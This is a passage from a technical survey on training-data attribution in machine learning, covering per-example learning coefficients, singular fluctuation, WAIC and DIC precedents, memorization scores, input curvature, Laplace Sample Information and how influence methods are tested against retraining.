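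Flat sets of minima cause a more basic problem, because the posterior need not contract to one point. The relation still holds if the loss on every example is constant along the flat set, as it is when one doubles the weights into a ReLU unit and halves those out of it. But suppose a small network can memorise only one of two wrong labels, A or B, and can do either equally well. As $s$ grows, the posterior may keep some mass on both solutions. The average loss on A then approaches a mixture of its losses under the two solutions, rather than its loss under the solution that training found. The integral would leave out this difference. A short sampling run that never leaves the trained solution would leave it out too, so the two could agree only because both omit it.

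The relation also assumes that training reached a minimum. If training stopped early, the classical influences on an example may not cancel. The posterior at high $s$ moves to a point of lower loss, so the pLLC measured from the stopping point includes the effect of further training. This is the same kind of problem as the non-convergence gap in retraining experiments.

### The learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation

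The two per-example measures add up to estimates of different quantities. The pLLCs sum to an estimate of the LLC, while the variances of the individual losses sum to what Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, calls the functional variance,

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}(\ell_i).$$

The singular fluctuation $\nu$ is the limit of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathbb{E}[V]$ as the dataset grows, where the average is over possible datasets. Its counterpart is $\lambda$, the learning coefficient of the model class. If the model is regular and can represent the true distribution exactly, both equal $d/2$. In singular models they generally differ. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) describes the geometric meaning of $\nu$ as still unknown.

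Linear regression shows how the two can agree in total even though the measures disagree about single examples. If the labels really have noise of variance 1, the squared residual of an example averages $1-h$ over datasets. The average of $V$ is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left(h_i(1-h_i)+\tfrac12h_i^2\right)=d-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^nh_i^2.$$

When no example has much leverage, this is close to $d$, so half of it is close to $d/2$. But if the label noise has variance 2 and the model assumes 1, the squared residuals double and $\nu$ becomes $d$, while the learning coefficient stays at $d/2$. Noisy labels increase the total self-influence without increasing the total complexity, for the same reason that a single pLLC did not depend on the label of the fifth point.

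This calculation agrees with the formula $\nu=\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$, which *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) gives for regular models. The matrix $I$ is the average of the products of the gradients, and $J$ is the Hessian of the expected loss. Watanabe's 2010 paper omits the factor $\tfrac12$, but the formula reduces to $d/2$ when $I=J$ only if that factor is included.

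The two coefficients also describe different aspects of prediction. When predictions average the model's probabilities over the posterior at $\beta=1$, Watanabe's results imply that the expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by about $\lambda/n$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ therefore measures how much loss is due to limited data. The loss on new data exceeds the loss on the training data by about $2\nu/n$, so the singular fluctuation $\nu$ measures how much the training loss underestimates the loss on new data.

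*Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025) identifies the singular fluctuation with the variance of the total log-likelihood and compares it to specific heat in physics. This disagrees with Watanabe's definition, which sums the variances of individual examples and omits the covariances between them. The variance of the total is the sum of every entry of the loss kernel, while $V$ sums only the diagonal. In the regression with doubled noise, the total log-likelihood has variance $d/2$, but $\nu$ is $d$. Watanabe's formulas imply that, at $\beta=1$, the variance of the total averages $\lambda+\nu'(1)$ for large datasets, where $\nu'$ is the derivative of $\nu$ with respect to $\beta$. In regular models $\nu'$ is zero, so the sum of the whole kernel estimates the learning coefficient $\lambda$.

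The same formulas show why the sum of the pLLCs must be interpreted carefully at $\beta=1$. On average, the posterior mean of the training loss exceeds the training loss at the best possible weights by $(\lambda/\beta-\nu)/n$ per example. At $\beta=1$ the two terms can be similar in size, so random features of the dataset affect the result. With $\beta=1/\log n$, which Lau and colleagues use, the first term is $\log n$ times larger than at $\beta=1$ and dominates in a large dataset. A singular model may therefore need one temperature to estimate the LLC well and another to compute influences for ordinary Bayesian prediction.

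### Precedents in Bayesian model comparison

Bayesian statisticians used quantities very close to the pLLC and the BIF long before anyone applied them to neural networks. They wanted to compare models whose parameter count poorly reflects their complexity. In a hierarchical model, for example, the separate parameters for each hospital or school may share so much information that they behave like far fewer parameters.

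Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues (2002), in *Bayesian measures of model complexity and fit*, proposed an effective number of parameters, $p_D$. The deviance is minus twice the log-likelihood, and $p_D$ is its average over the posterior minus its value at the posterior mean $\bar w$. In terms of the loss,

$$p_D=2\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(\bar w)\right).$$

This is twice the LLC estimate at $\beta=1$, with $\bar w$ in place of the trained weights. Adding $p_D$ to the average deviance gives the deviance information criterion (DIC), a score for comparing models. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also divided the fit and the complexity among the observations and suggested plotting one against the other, as "deviance residuals against leverages". Each of these leverages is closely related to the pLLC. In normal linear models the terms are actual leverages, and *DIC slides* (2006) gives $p_D$ as their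 sum.

In his published comment on the paper, *Contribution to discussion of paper*, Green (2002) interpreted $p_D$ differently. He split the data into a signal and normally distributed noise, and showed that $p_D$ compares the variance of the noise before and after seeing the data. With independent noise of variance 1, an observation's term is the posterior variance of its own noise. For the fifth point in the regression example, fitting reduces this variance only from 1 to 0.8, because no other point has a similar input that would help separate the signal in its label from the noise.

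The main difference between $p_D$ and the LLC estimate is the reference point: $p_D$ uses the posterior mean, while the LLC estimate uses the trained weights. In the two-weight network with loss $(uv-1)^2$, the points $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ both have zero loss, but their midpoint $(1.25,1.25)$ has a loss of about 0.32. If the posterior is spread along the zero-loss curve $uv=1$, its mean can have a higher loss than typical samples, which makes $p_D$ negative. Watanabe shows that in singular models the average of the DIC can approach the wrong value even with unlimited data. Using trained weights on the curve as the reference point avoids the problem.

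Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) is a similar precedent for the BIF. At $\beta=1$, WAIC adds $V/n$ to the average training loss of the posterior's predictions. Each observation contributes to $V$ the posterior variance of its own loss. This variance is the observation's Bayesian self-influence with the sign reversed, and it is also a diagonal entry of the loss kernel. Adam and colleagues used it to find mislabelled images. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes that WAIC evaluates predictions averaged over the posterior, while DIC evaluates the prediction from a single set of parameters.

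Separate variances are also easier to estimate than the variance of the total. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) reports that estimating the DIC's number of parameters from the total variance is notoriously unreliable, and attributes WAIC's greater stability to computing a variance for each data point before adding them up. The warning about the total variance also applies to the covariance check above. The paper also warns against reading too much into the sum as a measure of complexity, because the sum is meant to correct an estimate of predictive accuracy.

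Watanabe proved that WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree for large datasets, including in singular models that meet his conditions. His expansion shows that, at $\beta=1$, removing an example from the posterior raises the loss of the averaged prediction for that example by the variance of the example's loss, plus corrections from the fourth and higher even cumulants. These cumulants describe the shape of the loss distribution beyond its variance. For the first point of the original regression, the variance is 0.0513 and the exact rise is 0.0514.

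For the fifth point, the variance is 0.32 and the exact rise is 0.51, so the approximation is much worse at high leverage. Both numbers are large even though deleting the point changes neither the fitted slope nor the loss at that slope. The Bayesian prediction gets worse because the model becomes less certain about the slope and spreads its probability over a wider range of labels. Whether the fifth point is influential therefore depends on whether we measure the change in the best fit or in the confidence of the prediction.

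## Other measures of memorization and difficulty

Most research on memorization in neural networks measures it by retraining instead of using a Hessian or a posterior. Several other measures are designed to reproduce the result with less compute, from a single training run. Researchers often conflate three properties of an example. An example is difficult if the network learns it late or unreliably. It is memorized if the network gets its label right only because the example was in the training data. It affects other examples if its presence changes the network's predictions on them. A mislabelled image is usually difficult and memorized, but it rarely helps the network predict other examples.

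### The memorization score

Vitaly Feldman defined the memorization score in a theoretical paper, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to estimate it. Let $f_S$ be a network trained on the dataset $S$ with a random seed, and $f_{S\setminus i}$ one trained without example $i$. The score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[f_S(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[f_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i],$$

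where the probabilities are over seeds. If a photograph of a cat has the label "chair", networks trained on it may learn to answer "chair", but networks trained without it will almost never do so, and its score is close to 1. An ordinary photograph of a cat has a score close to 0.

The memorization score is therefore self-influence measured by real retraining and averaged over seeds. Replacing the second appearance of the example with another one gives the cross-influence of $i$ on $j$,

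$$\mathrm{xinf}(i,j)=\Pr[f_S(x_j)=y_j]-\Pr[f_{S\setminus i}(x_j)=y_j].$$

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) credits this term to Kulynych and colleagues. Feldman and Zhang had used the same quantity for test examples and called it influence. Both quantities are positive when the example helps, whereas an influence on the loss is then negative. They also depend only on whether the networks answer correctly. If removing an image lowers the probability of its label from 0.99 to 0.6 in every run, its loss rises by 0.5, but its memorization score is zero because the networks still answer correctly.

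Measuring the score directly for $n$ examples with a standard error of $\sigma$ takes about $n/\sigma^2$ training runs, or five million for 50,000 examples and an error of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not, so each network contributed to the scores of all examples. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet. Their error bound is about 0.035 for 4,000 networks and 0.05 for 2,000. The same networks can also be used to estimate every cross-influence.

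The estimator measures a slightly different quantity from the definition, because it averages the effect of adding an example to a random subset. Suppose two training images are so similar that the network needs to train on only one of them to classify both correctly. Removing one from the full dataset changes nothing, so its exact score is 0. But a random 70% subset lacks the other image about 30% of the time, so the estimated score is about 0.3.

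### The long-tail argument

Standard training readily memorizes wrong labels, even though this can't help a network classify new images. Feldman attributes this to the many rare subpopulations in natural data. Suppose 5,000 kinds of image each make up one in 50,000 of all images. A training set of 50,000 will contain about 1,840 of these kinds exactly once. Those kinds make up 3.7% of new images, and a network can classify them only by memorizing the single training example of each. A mislabelled image also looks like the only example of its kind, so an algorithm that memorizes the useful examples has to memorize mislabelled ones too.

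Feldman and Zhang tested this by removing memorized examples and retraining. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. This supports the theory only weakly. Most random images are easy and largely redundant, so we would expect removing difficult images to lower accuracy more even if memorization had no special benefit.

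A better test used cross-influence. In CIFAR-100, there were 1,015 pairs in which a training image with a score of at least 0.25 raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. These pairs included 888 different test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%. Some drop was expected because the pairs were selected for high influence. The more informative result is that this drop accounted for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost on the whole test set. The removed images had therefore helped almost no other test images, as the theory predicts for training images that are the only examples of rare kinds.

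Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and a network gains less from memorizing when the test set contains no such matches. However, more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) extend the argument by proving that memorizing features seen only once can help a linear model predict examples that combine several of them, even if no training example combined them.

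A high memorization score doesn't show that a training example is useful. Measuring an example's effect on others requires cross-influence. For the CIFAR-100 networks, 18,099 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, but the 1,015 high-influence pairs include at most 1,015 of them. At least 94% of the memorized images therefore had no large individual effect on any test image of their class. Some may help with rare images that the test set of 10,000 lacks.

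Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that made training 720 times faster. They trained one network on all the data, kept its features fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had scores above 0.25, so the features had already encoded the memorized labels. Influence or leverage calculations restricted to a network's last layer could miss memorization for the same reason.

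### Derivatives with respect to the input

The gradients and Hessians of the earlier sections describe how the loss changes when the weights change. One can also keep the weights fixed and change the input, for example by altering the pixels of an image. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, treats the two kinds of gradient as separate families. In linear regression, with prediction $x^\top w$ and residual $r$, the derivatives are

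$$\nabla_w\ell=-r\,x,\quad \nabla_w^2\ell=xx^\top,\qquad \nabla_x\ell=-r\,w,\quad \nabla_x^2\ell=ww^\top.$$

The curvature with respect to the weights depends on the example and determines its leverage, but the curvature with respect to the input is the same for every example. In the previous section's five-point regression, the input curvature could therefore not be used to distinguish the fifth point from the others, although that point has 16 times their leverage.

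Classification networks are nonlinear, so their input curvature varies. For a logistic regression it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. The curvature is therefore highest for examples near the boundary between classes, and almost zero for an example the network has memorized with high confidence. This is one reason to measure it throughout training rather than only at the end.

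Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, use the average

$$\mathrm{Curv}(x)=\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta v_j;w_t)-\nabla_x\ell(x;w_t)\big\rVert^2$$

over $T$ epochs and $k$ random directions $v_j$, whose entries are all 1 or $-1$. The number $\delta$ is a small step size. Up to a constant, each term estimates the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian, and the calculation never forms that matrix. The measure takes about $k$ times the computation of ordinary training, which is still about a thousand times less than Feldman and Zhang's estimator.

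With weight decay, the curvatures had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. An earlier version of the curvature measure, computed at the end of training in a single direction, reached only 0.17 on CIFAR-100. Cosine similarity makes the agreement look better than it is, because it doesn't subtract the means. For example, two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if each list's standard deviation equals its mean.

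Input curvature was more successful at finding wrong labels. When Garg and colleagues changed between 1% and 10% of the labels in MNIST, curvature separated the mislabeled examples from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 99.9%. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell from 91% to 84% as the share of wrong labels grew. Another measure, based on how soon the network forgets an example when training continues without it, scored 91% to 95%. Combining the two gave the best results.

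In networks trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels, such as "girl" and "baby". Feldman and Zhang's scores don't pick out these pairs. Garg and colleagues suggest that the networks used to compute those scores had not trained long enough to memorize the pairs fully, and that duplicates make the scores unreliable. The definition of the scores may also contribute. A network must give two identical images the same answer, so its average accuracy on the pair is at most 50%. If a network trained without one copy always predicts the other copy's label, the pair's average score is only 0.5, too low for the top of a ranking.

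Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, offer a theoretical reason for the agreement with memorization scores. If the dataset contains a similar example and the loss changes little between the two, a network trained on the similar one should also do well on the other. Under assumptions that include a loss between 0 and $\ell_{\max}$, they prove that with high probability

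$$|\mathrm{mem}(i)|\le\frac{1}{\ell_{\max}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2\ell_i\big]+c,$$

where the average is over networks trained without example $i$.

The bound is too loose to explain the measurements. The constant $c$ includes $(4n-1)g/\ell_{\max}$, where $g$ bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new data. Memorization scores cannot exceed 1, but with 50,000 examples this term alone is larger than 1 unless $g$ is below about $\ell_{\max}/200{,}000$. The inequality also concerns networks that never trained on the example, while Garg and colleagues measured curvature in a network that did. In experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Ravikumar and colleagues did find a roughly linear relationship between curvature and memorization scores.

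*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies input curvature to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Curvature on the training data tracked how often the model reproduced the images it copied most often, but validation loss did not reveal memorization.

### Sums over a training run

Networks tend to learn memorized examples late, so one can simply record how long an example remains badly fitted. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up its loss over training and call the total the cumulative sample loss. The cumulative sample gradient (CSG), from Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, adds up the squared gradient with respect to the input:

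$$\mathrm{CSG}(i)=\sum_t\lVert\nabla_x\ell_i(w_t)\rVert^2.$$

Training already computes nearly everything needed for CSG. The CSG paper also finds that the average input gradient rises, peaks and then declines at about the same time as the size of the weights. Stopping at the peak reduces computation further. According to the abstract, CSG is up to five orders of magnitude faster to compute than memorization scores.

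Papernotes' summary of *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* gives two theorems. One bounds an example's expected CSG above by a linear function of when the network learns the example, and the other by a multiple of the example's memorization score. Both assume a bounded loss and a training procedure whose result changes little when one example is removed. These upper bounds don't guarantee that CSG ranks examples in the same order as learning time or memorization score.

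The summary also gives correlations with Feldman and Zhang's published scores. SGAL, a variant from the same paper, adds up the loss but stops early.

| Measure | Relative computation | Correlation, CIFAR-100 | Correlation, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sample loss | 1 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SGAL | 0.1–0.3 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| CSG | 0.1–0.3 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| TracIn | 26 | 0.71 | – |
| Input curvature | 14 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

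The plain sum of losses agrees best, which suggests that gradients and curvature add little information beyond how long the example stays badly fitted. In the same comparison on CIFAR-100, input curvature has a correlation of 0.49 but a cosine similarity of 0.69, so the cosine exaggerates the agreement.

A measure's agreement with memorization scores also doesn't reliably predict how well it finds wrong labels. According to the summary, SGAL correlates better with the scores than CSG does, but when 30% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, SGAL detected the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.99 for CSG.

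These sums directly measure difficulty. They measure memorization only to the extent that examples learned late are also those the network could not have predicted from the other examples. Suppose a network takes a long time to learn a rule of arithmetic but then applies it to every problem. Each problem has a large cumulative loss, yet removing any one of them from the training set would make no difference.

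Other common measures also mostly reflect difficulty. The gradient norm $\lVert\nabla_w\ell_i\rVert$ is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the weights and takes one backward pass per example. It is close to zero for a memorized example at the end of training, so it is more informative early on. A forgetting count is the number of times an example goes from correctly to incorrectly classified during training, and it requires only a record of the predictions. Feldman and Zhang cite evidence that examples with a count of zero tend to contribute little to accuracy, but they consider forgetting not directly related to their score. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, mention forgetting and the size of early errors among the signals used to find corrupted labels. Prediction depth is the earliest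 layer such that a nearest-neighbour classifier, applied to the network's internal values at that layer and at every later one, gives the network's final answer. It needs only a finished network, but it requires storing the internal values of many training examples. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) tested a related measure, the training step after which the network always classifies an example correctly. On CIFAR-100, this measure closely followed Feldman and Zhang's estimates, which followed leave-one-out scores for 150 images. Those scores came from a single network per deletion, so they include a lot of seed noise.

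### Laplace Sample Information

Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *Laplace Sample Information*, measure how much an example changes the whole distribution over weights. They train with and without the example, approximate each posterior by a normal distribution around the trained weights, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If $\Delta$ is the change in the $d$ weights after retraining and $H_{-i}$ is the new Hessian, Laplace Sample Information (LSI) is

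$$\mathrm{LSI}(i)=\tfrac12\left[\mathrm{tr}(H_{-i}H^{-1})-d+\Delta^\top H_{-i}\Delta+\log\frac{\det H}{\det H_{-i}}\right].$$

The term with $\Delta$ measures how far the best fit moves, and the others measure how the uncertainty around it changes. In linear regression with leverage $h$ and residual $r$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{LSI}=\tfrac12\left[\frac{r^2h}{1-h}-h-\log(1-h)\right].$$

With its original label, the fifth point has an LSI of 0.40, compared with 0.027 for the first point. Deleting the fifth point doesn't change the slope but makes it much less certain. LSI therefore measures the information an example gives about the weights, which is different from both difficulty and memorization.

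LSI is closely related to the Bayesian influence function. Removing an example multiplies the posterior density by $e^{\ell_i(w)}$ before rescaling. With an exact posterior instead of the normal approximation, and an inverse temperature of 1, the divergence is

$$\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\ell_i}]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\ell_i)+\dots$$

The leading term is half the size of the example's Bayesian self-influence, and the remaining terms are small if the example's loss varies little. One could therefore estimate LSI from samples of a single posterior. In a neural network, however, LSI also includes the distance between two separately trained sets of weights. Two ReLU networks can compute the same function with different weights, so LSI may be large even if their predictions are the same.

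Retraining a large network once for each left-out example would take too much computation. Kaiser and colleagues instead retrain a small classifier on features from a fixed, pretrained network, which is at least a thousand times faster, and they keep only the diagonal of the Hessian. They report that LSI separates typical from atypical examples, finds wrong labels, and ranks examples in an order that transfers well to larger models. The shortcut resembles the one that failed for Feldman and Zhang, whose fixed features came from a network trained on the same examples they were studying. For CIFAR images, Kaiser and colleagues avoided this problem by using features learned from ImageNet. But they also studied two subsets of ImageNet, where the features may already reflect some of the labels.

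### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates are the clearest case where a model can retain an example even though leaving it out changes little. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter language model GPT-Neo, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. The set contained 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates, made by replacing one token of an answer with a random one. They measured self-influence as the rise in a record's average loss when it was absent from the training data. They also gave the model each question and compared its answer with the recorded one using BLEU, a measure of text overlap that ranges from 0 to 1.

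| | Unique records | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| BLEU overlap with the recorded answer | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence, but the model's answers overlapped with the recorded answers about five times as much. When one record was absent, at least one of its four near-duplicates was present in 15 out of 16 cases on average. If all four were always present, as in true leave-one-out retraining, self-influence would probably be even lower. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found the same tendency in ordinary text. Among about 38,000 texts with near-duplicates, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and self-influence was $-0.39$.

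Cross-influence, the influence of other training records on a record, can reveal near-duplicates that self-influence misses. For each record, Meeus and colleagues divided the largest influence of any training record on it by the second largest. A ratio close to 1 means that another record is nearly as important as the record itself. Among CIFAR-10 images with above-median self-influence, the image with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a visibly similar image had an influence of 0.6681 on it. Five more images with very low ratios also had near-duplicates. These are the most extreme cases out of 20,000, so they don't show how reliably the ratio finds duplicates in general.

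Whether to call the near-duplicates memorized depends on the purpose. If someone asks a company to delete one record, self-influence correctly predicts that retraining without it will change little. But the model may still reproduce most of the text, which is what matters for privacy. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish "untraining", which removes the effect of particular examples, from "unlearning", which removes everything the model learned about the content they represent.

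The other measures also differ in how strongly they react to duplicates. In the five-point regression with the last label changed to 5, adding a second copy of the fifth point reduces its LSI from 0.48 to 0.08. The second copy also nearly eliminates the effect that deleting one copy has on the loss, but it only roughly halves the pLLC. If neural networks behave similarly, the pLLC should rank near-duplicates much higher than the memorization score does. One could test this with the memorization scores that Feldman and Zhang published for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The test would have to average the pLLC over several networks, because the memorization score describes a training procedure, while the pLLC describes a single trained network.

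## How attribution methods fare against retraining

Feldman and Zhang obtained their memorization scores by training thousands of networks on different subsets of the data. Researchers test attribution methods similarly, by changing the training data, retraining, and comparing the results with the method's predictions. A method can do very well in one test and badly in another, because its performance depends on how many examples the researchers remove, how they choose them, and how they handle the randomness of training.

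### Removing one example or the top of a ranking

In a leave-one-out test, researchers retrain the model without each of a few dozen examples in turn, then correlate the measured changes in some quantity $\phi$, usually the loss on a query, with the predicted changes. They mostly test the examples with the highest scores, because those should have effects large enough to measure. A high correlation therefore shows that the method orders these examples correctly, but not that it has found all the influential ones.

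In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much the choice of examples matters, using a small MNIST network like Koh and Liang's. For the 100 training images with the highest scores, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. It was much lower for 100 images around the 30th percentile. These images have small and similar scores, so noise in the measured effects can easily change their order.

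A removal test deletes all the top-ranked training examples at once and retrains the model. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* removed the top and bottom 10% of training examples in this way, and compared the results with those from removing random examples and the examples with scores closest to zero. Other researchers count how many top-ranked examples they must remove before the model's prediction changes.

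Removal tests measure the combined effect of removing several examples, so they can favour a method whose individual scores are wrong. Suppose two near-duplicates both support a prediction. Leave-one-out retraining gives each an influence of about zero, so a method that predicted this perfectly would leave both in the data. A crude similarity search would remove both, and the prediction would change. Removal tests also take a lot of computation, since each combination of method and query needs its own retrained models.

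### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in their paper on TRAK, and it has become the usual test. One set of retrained models serves every query and every method. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Wang and colleagues use 100 subsets, each containing half of the data.
2. Train one or more models on each subset and record the average value of $\phi$.
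3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the recorded values. This correlation compares only their rank order.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other queries and average the results.

For example, suppose there are six training examples, A to F, and a method estimates their influence on the loss for one query as −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Training on four subsets gives these invented results:

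| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Average loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | −0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A, D, F | −0.3 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| B, C, F | −0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 4 |
| C, D, E | 0.0 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |

The method puts the last two subsets in the wrong order. With $K$ subsets and rank differences $d_k$, the Spearman correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\cdot 2}{4\cdot 15}=0.8.$$

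Multiplying every score by 1,000 would leave the LDS at 0.8, so the LDS does not measure how well a method predicts the size of an effect. It is also a weak test of the scores of single examples. If F's score were −0.05 instead of 0.2, F would be classed as helpful instead of harmful, but the order of the four sums, and so the LDS, would stay the same.

If the effects of the examples on $\phi$ add up, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual sums over random subsets of a fixed size equals the correlation, across individual examples, between their scores and their true effects. The Spearman correlation is usually slightly lower. An LDS of 0.5 would therefore mean that the scores account for roughly a quarter of the variance in the true effects, if training adds no noise.

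Under the same assumption, a method can miss the most important example with almost no drop in correlation. Suppose 10,000 examples have effects of 0.1 or −0.1, in equal numbers, and one more has an effect of 1. A method that scores the last example zero and all the others correctly still has a correlation of 0.995. A wrongly extreme score lowers the correlation much more. In the table above, a score of −5 for F would reduce the LDS from 0.8 to 0. Wang and colleagues point out this sensitivity to badly scaled scores. In a removal test, F would be only one wrong example among those removed.

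The LDS also averages over interactions, as Feldman and Zhang's estimator does. Suppose a network classifies a query correctly whenever its training data contains at least one of two near-duplicates. With random halves of a large dataset, the LDS favors a score of 0.5 for each copy, although each copy's true leave-one-out effect is zero. Even these scores would explain only two thirds of the variance in the outcome, because a sum of separate scores cannot represent "at least one".

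### Early doubts about influence functions

Koh and Liang showed in 2017 that influence functions could predict the effect of deletions in a network with 2,616 weights. Basu and colleagues tested whether this works for other networks and reached a pessimistic conclusion. They began with networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, which were small enough to let them invert the exact Hessian. With weight decay, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured effects. Without it, the Hessian was singular and needed damping, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Using the iterative solver instead of the exact inverse made little difference, so solver error was not the main problem in these networks.

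They then tested standard image networks. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss, found the 40 training images with the most influence on it, and continued training with one of those images left out at a time. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
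| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

People often cite this work for the claim that influence functions need weight decay and shallow networks. The MNIST results support both parts, but on CIFAR-10 three of the five networks did better without weight decay. With only 40 images, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so many differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. The choice of test image also mattered. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, replacing the hardest image with one of median loss lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.09.

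On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that the measured effects were meaningful at this scale. When they trained for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, far more than one would expect from removing a single image. They suggested removing groups of examples instead, as the LDS does.

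Several later papers examined whether the tests were at fault. Bae and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to the kind of retraining, as described earlier, and found no strong effect of depth. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments, starting with models that satisfy the convexity assumption, and analysed the metrics and procedures used for validation. Wang and colleagues blame poor solvers for some of the bad results, noting that scores from the iterative solver LiSSA did worse than plain gradient similarity in some published comparisons. LiSSA makes fewer approximations than EK-FAC in principle, so these results probably reflect a solver that was badly tuned or stopped too soon.

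Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained weights gave similar correlations with the influence estimates, but Bae and colleagues found large differences between the two kinds of retraining in most of their networks. The effect of the starting point may depend on the network, so a check on one model is not enough to justify continuing from the trained weights in others.

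### Noise between training runs

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Data Attribution* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) argues that the effect of a single example is often too small to distinguish from the differences between training runs. As a rough illustration, suppose one example changes the loss on a query by 0.001, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring the example's effect with a standard error of 0.001 would take about 5,000 pairs of training runs.

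Random halves of the data are much easier to tell apart. If the effects are additive, the loss varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.05, as much as it varies between seeds. Even a perfect method would then have a correlation with the results of only about 0.71 with one training run per subset, or 0.95 with ten. Two papers that train different numbers of models per subset can therefore report different scores for the same method.

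Ilyas and Engstrom, in *MAGIC*, write the expected squared error of a prediction as the sum of two parts. If $\hat f$ is the prediction for some dataset and $f$ the result of a random training run on it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

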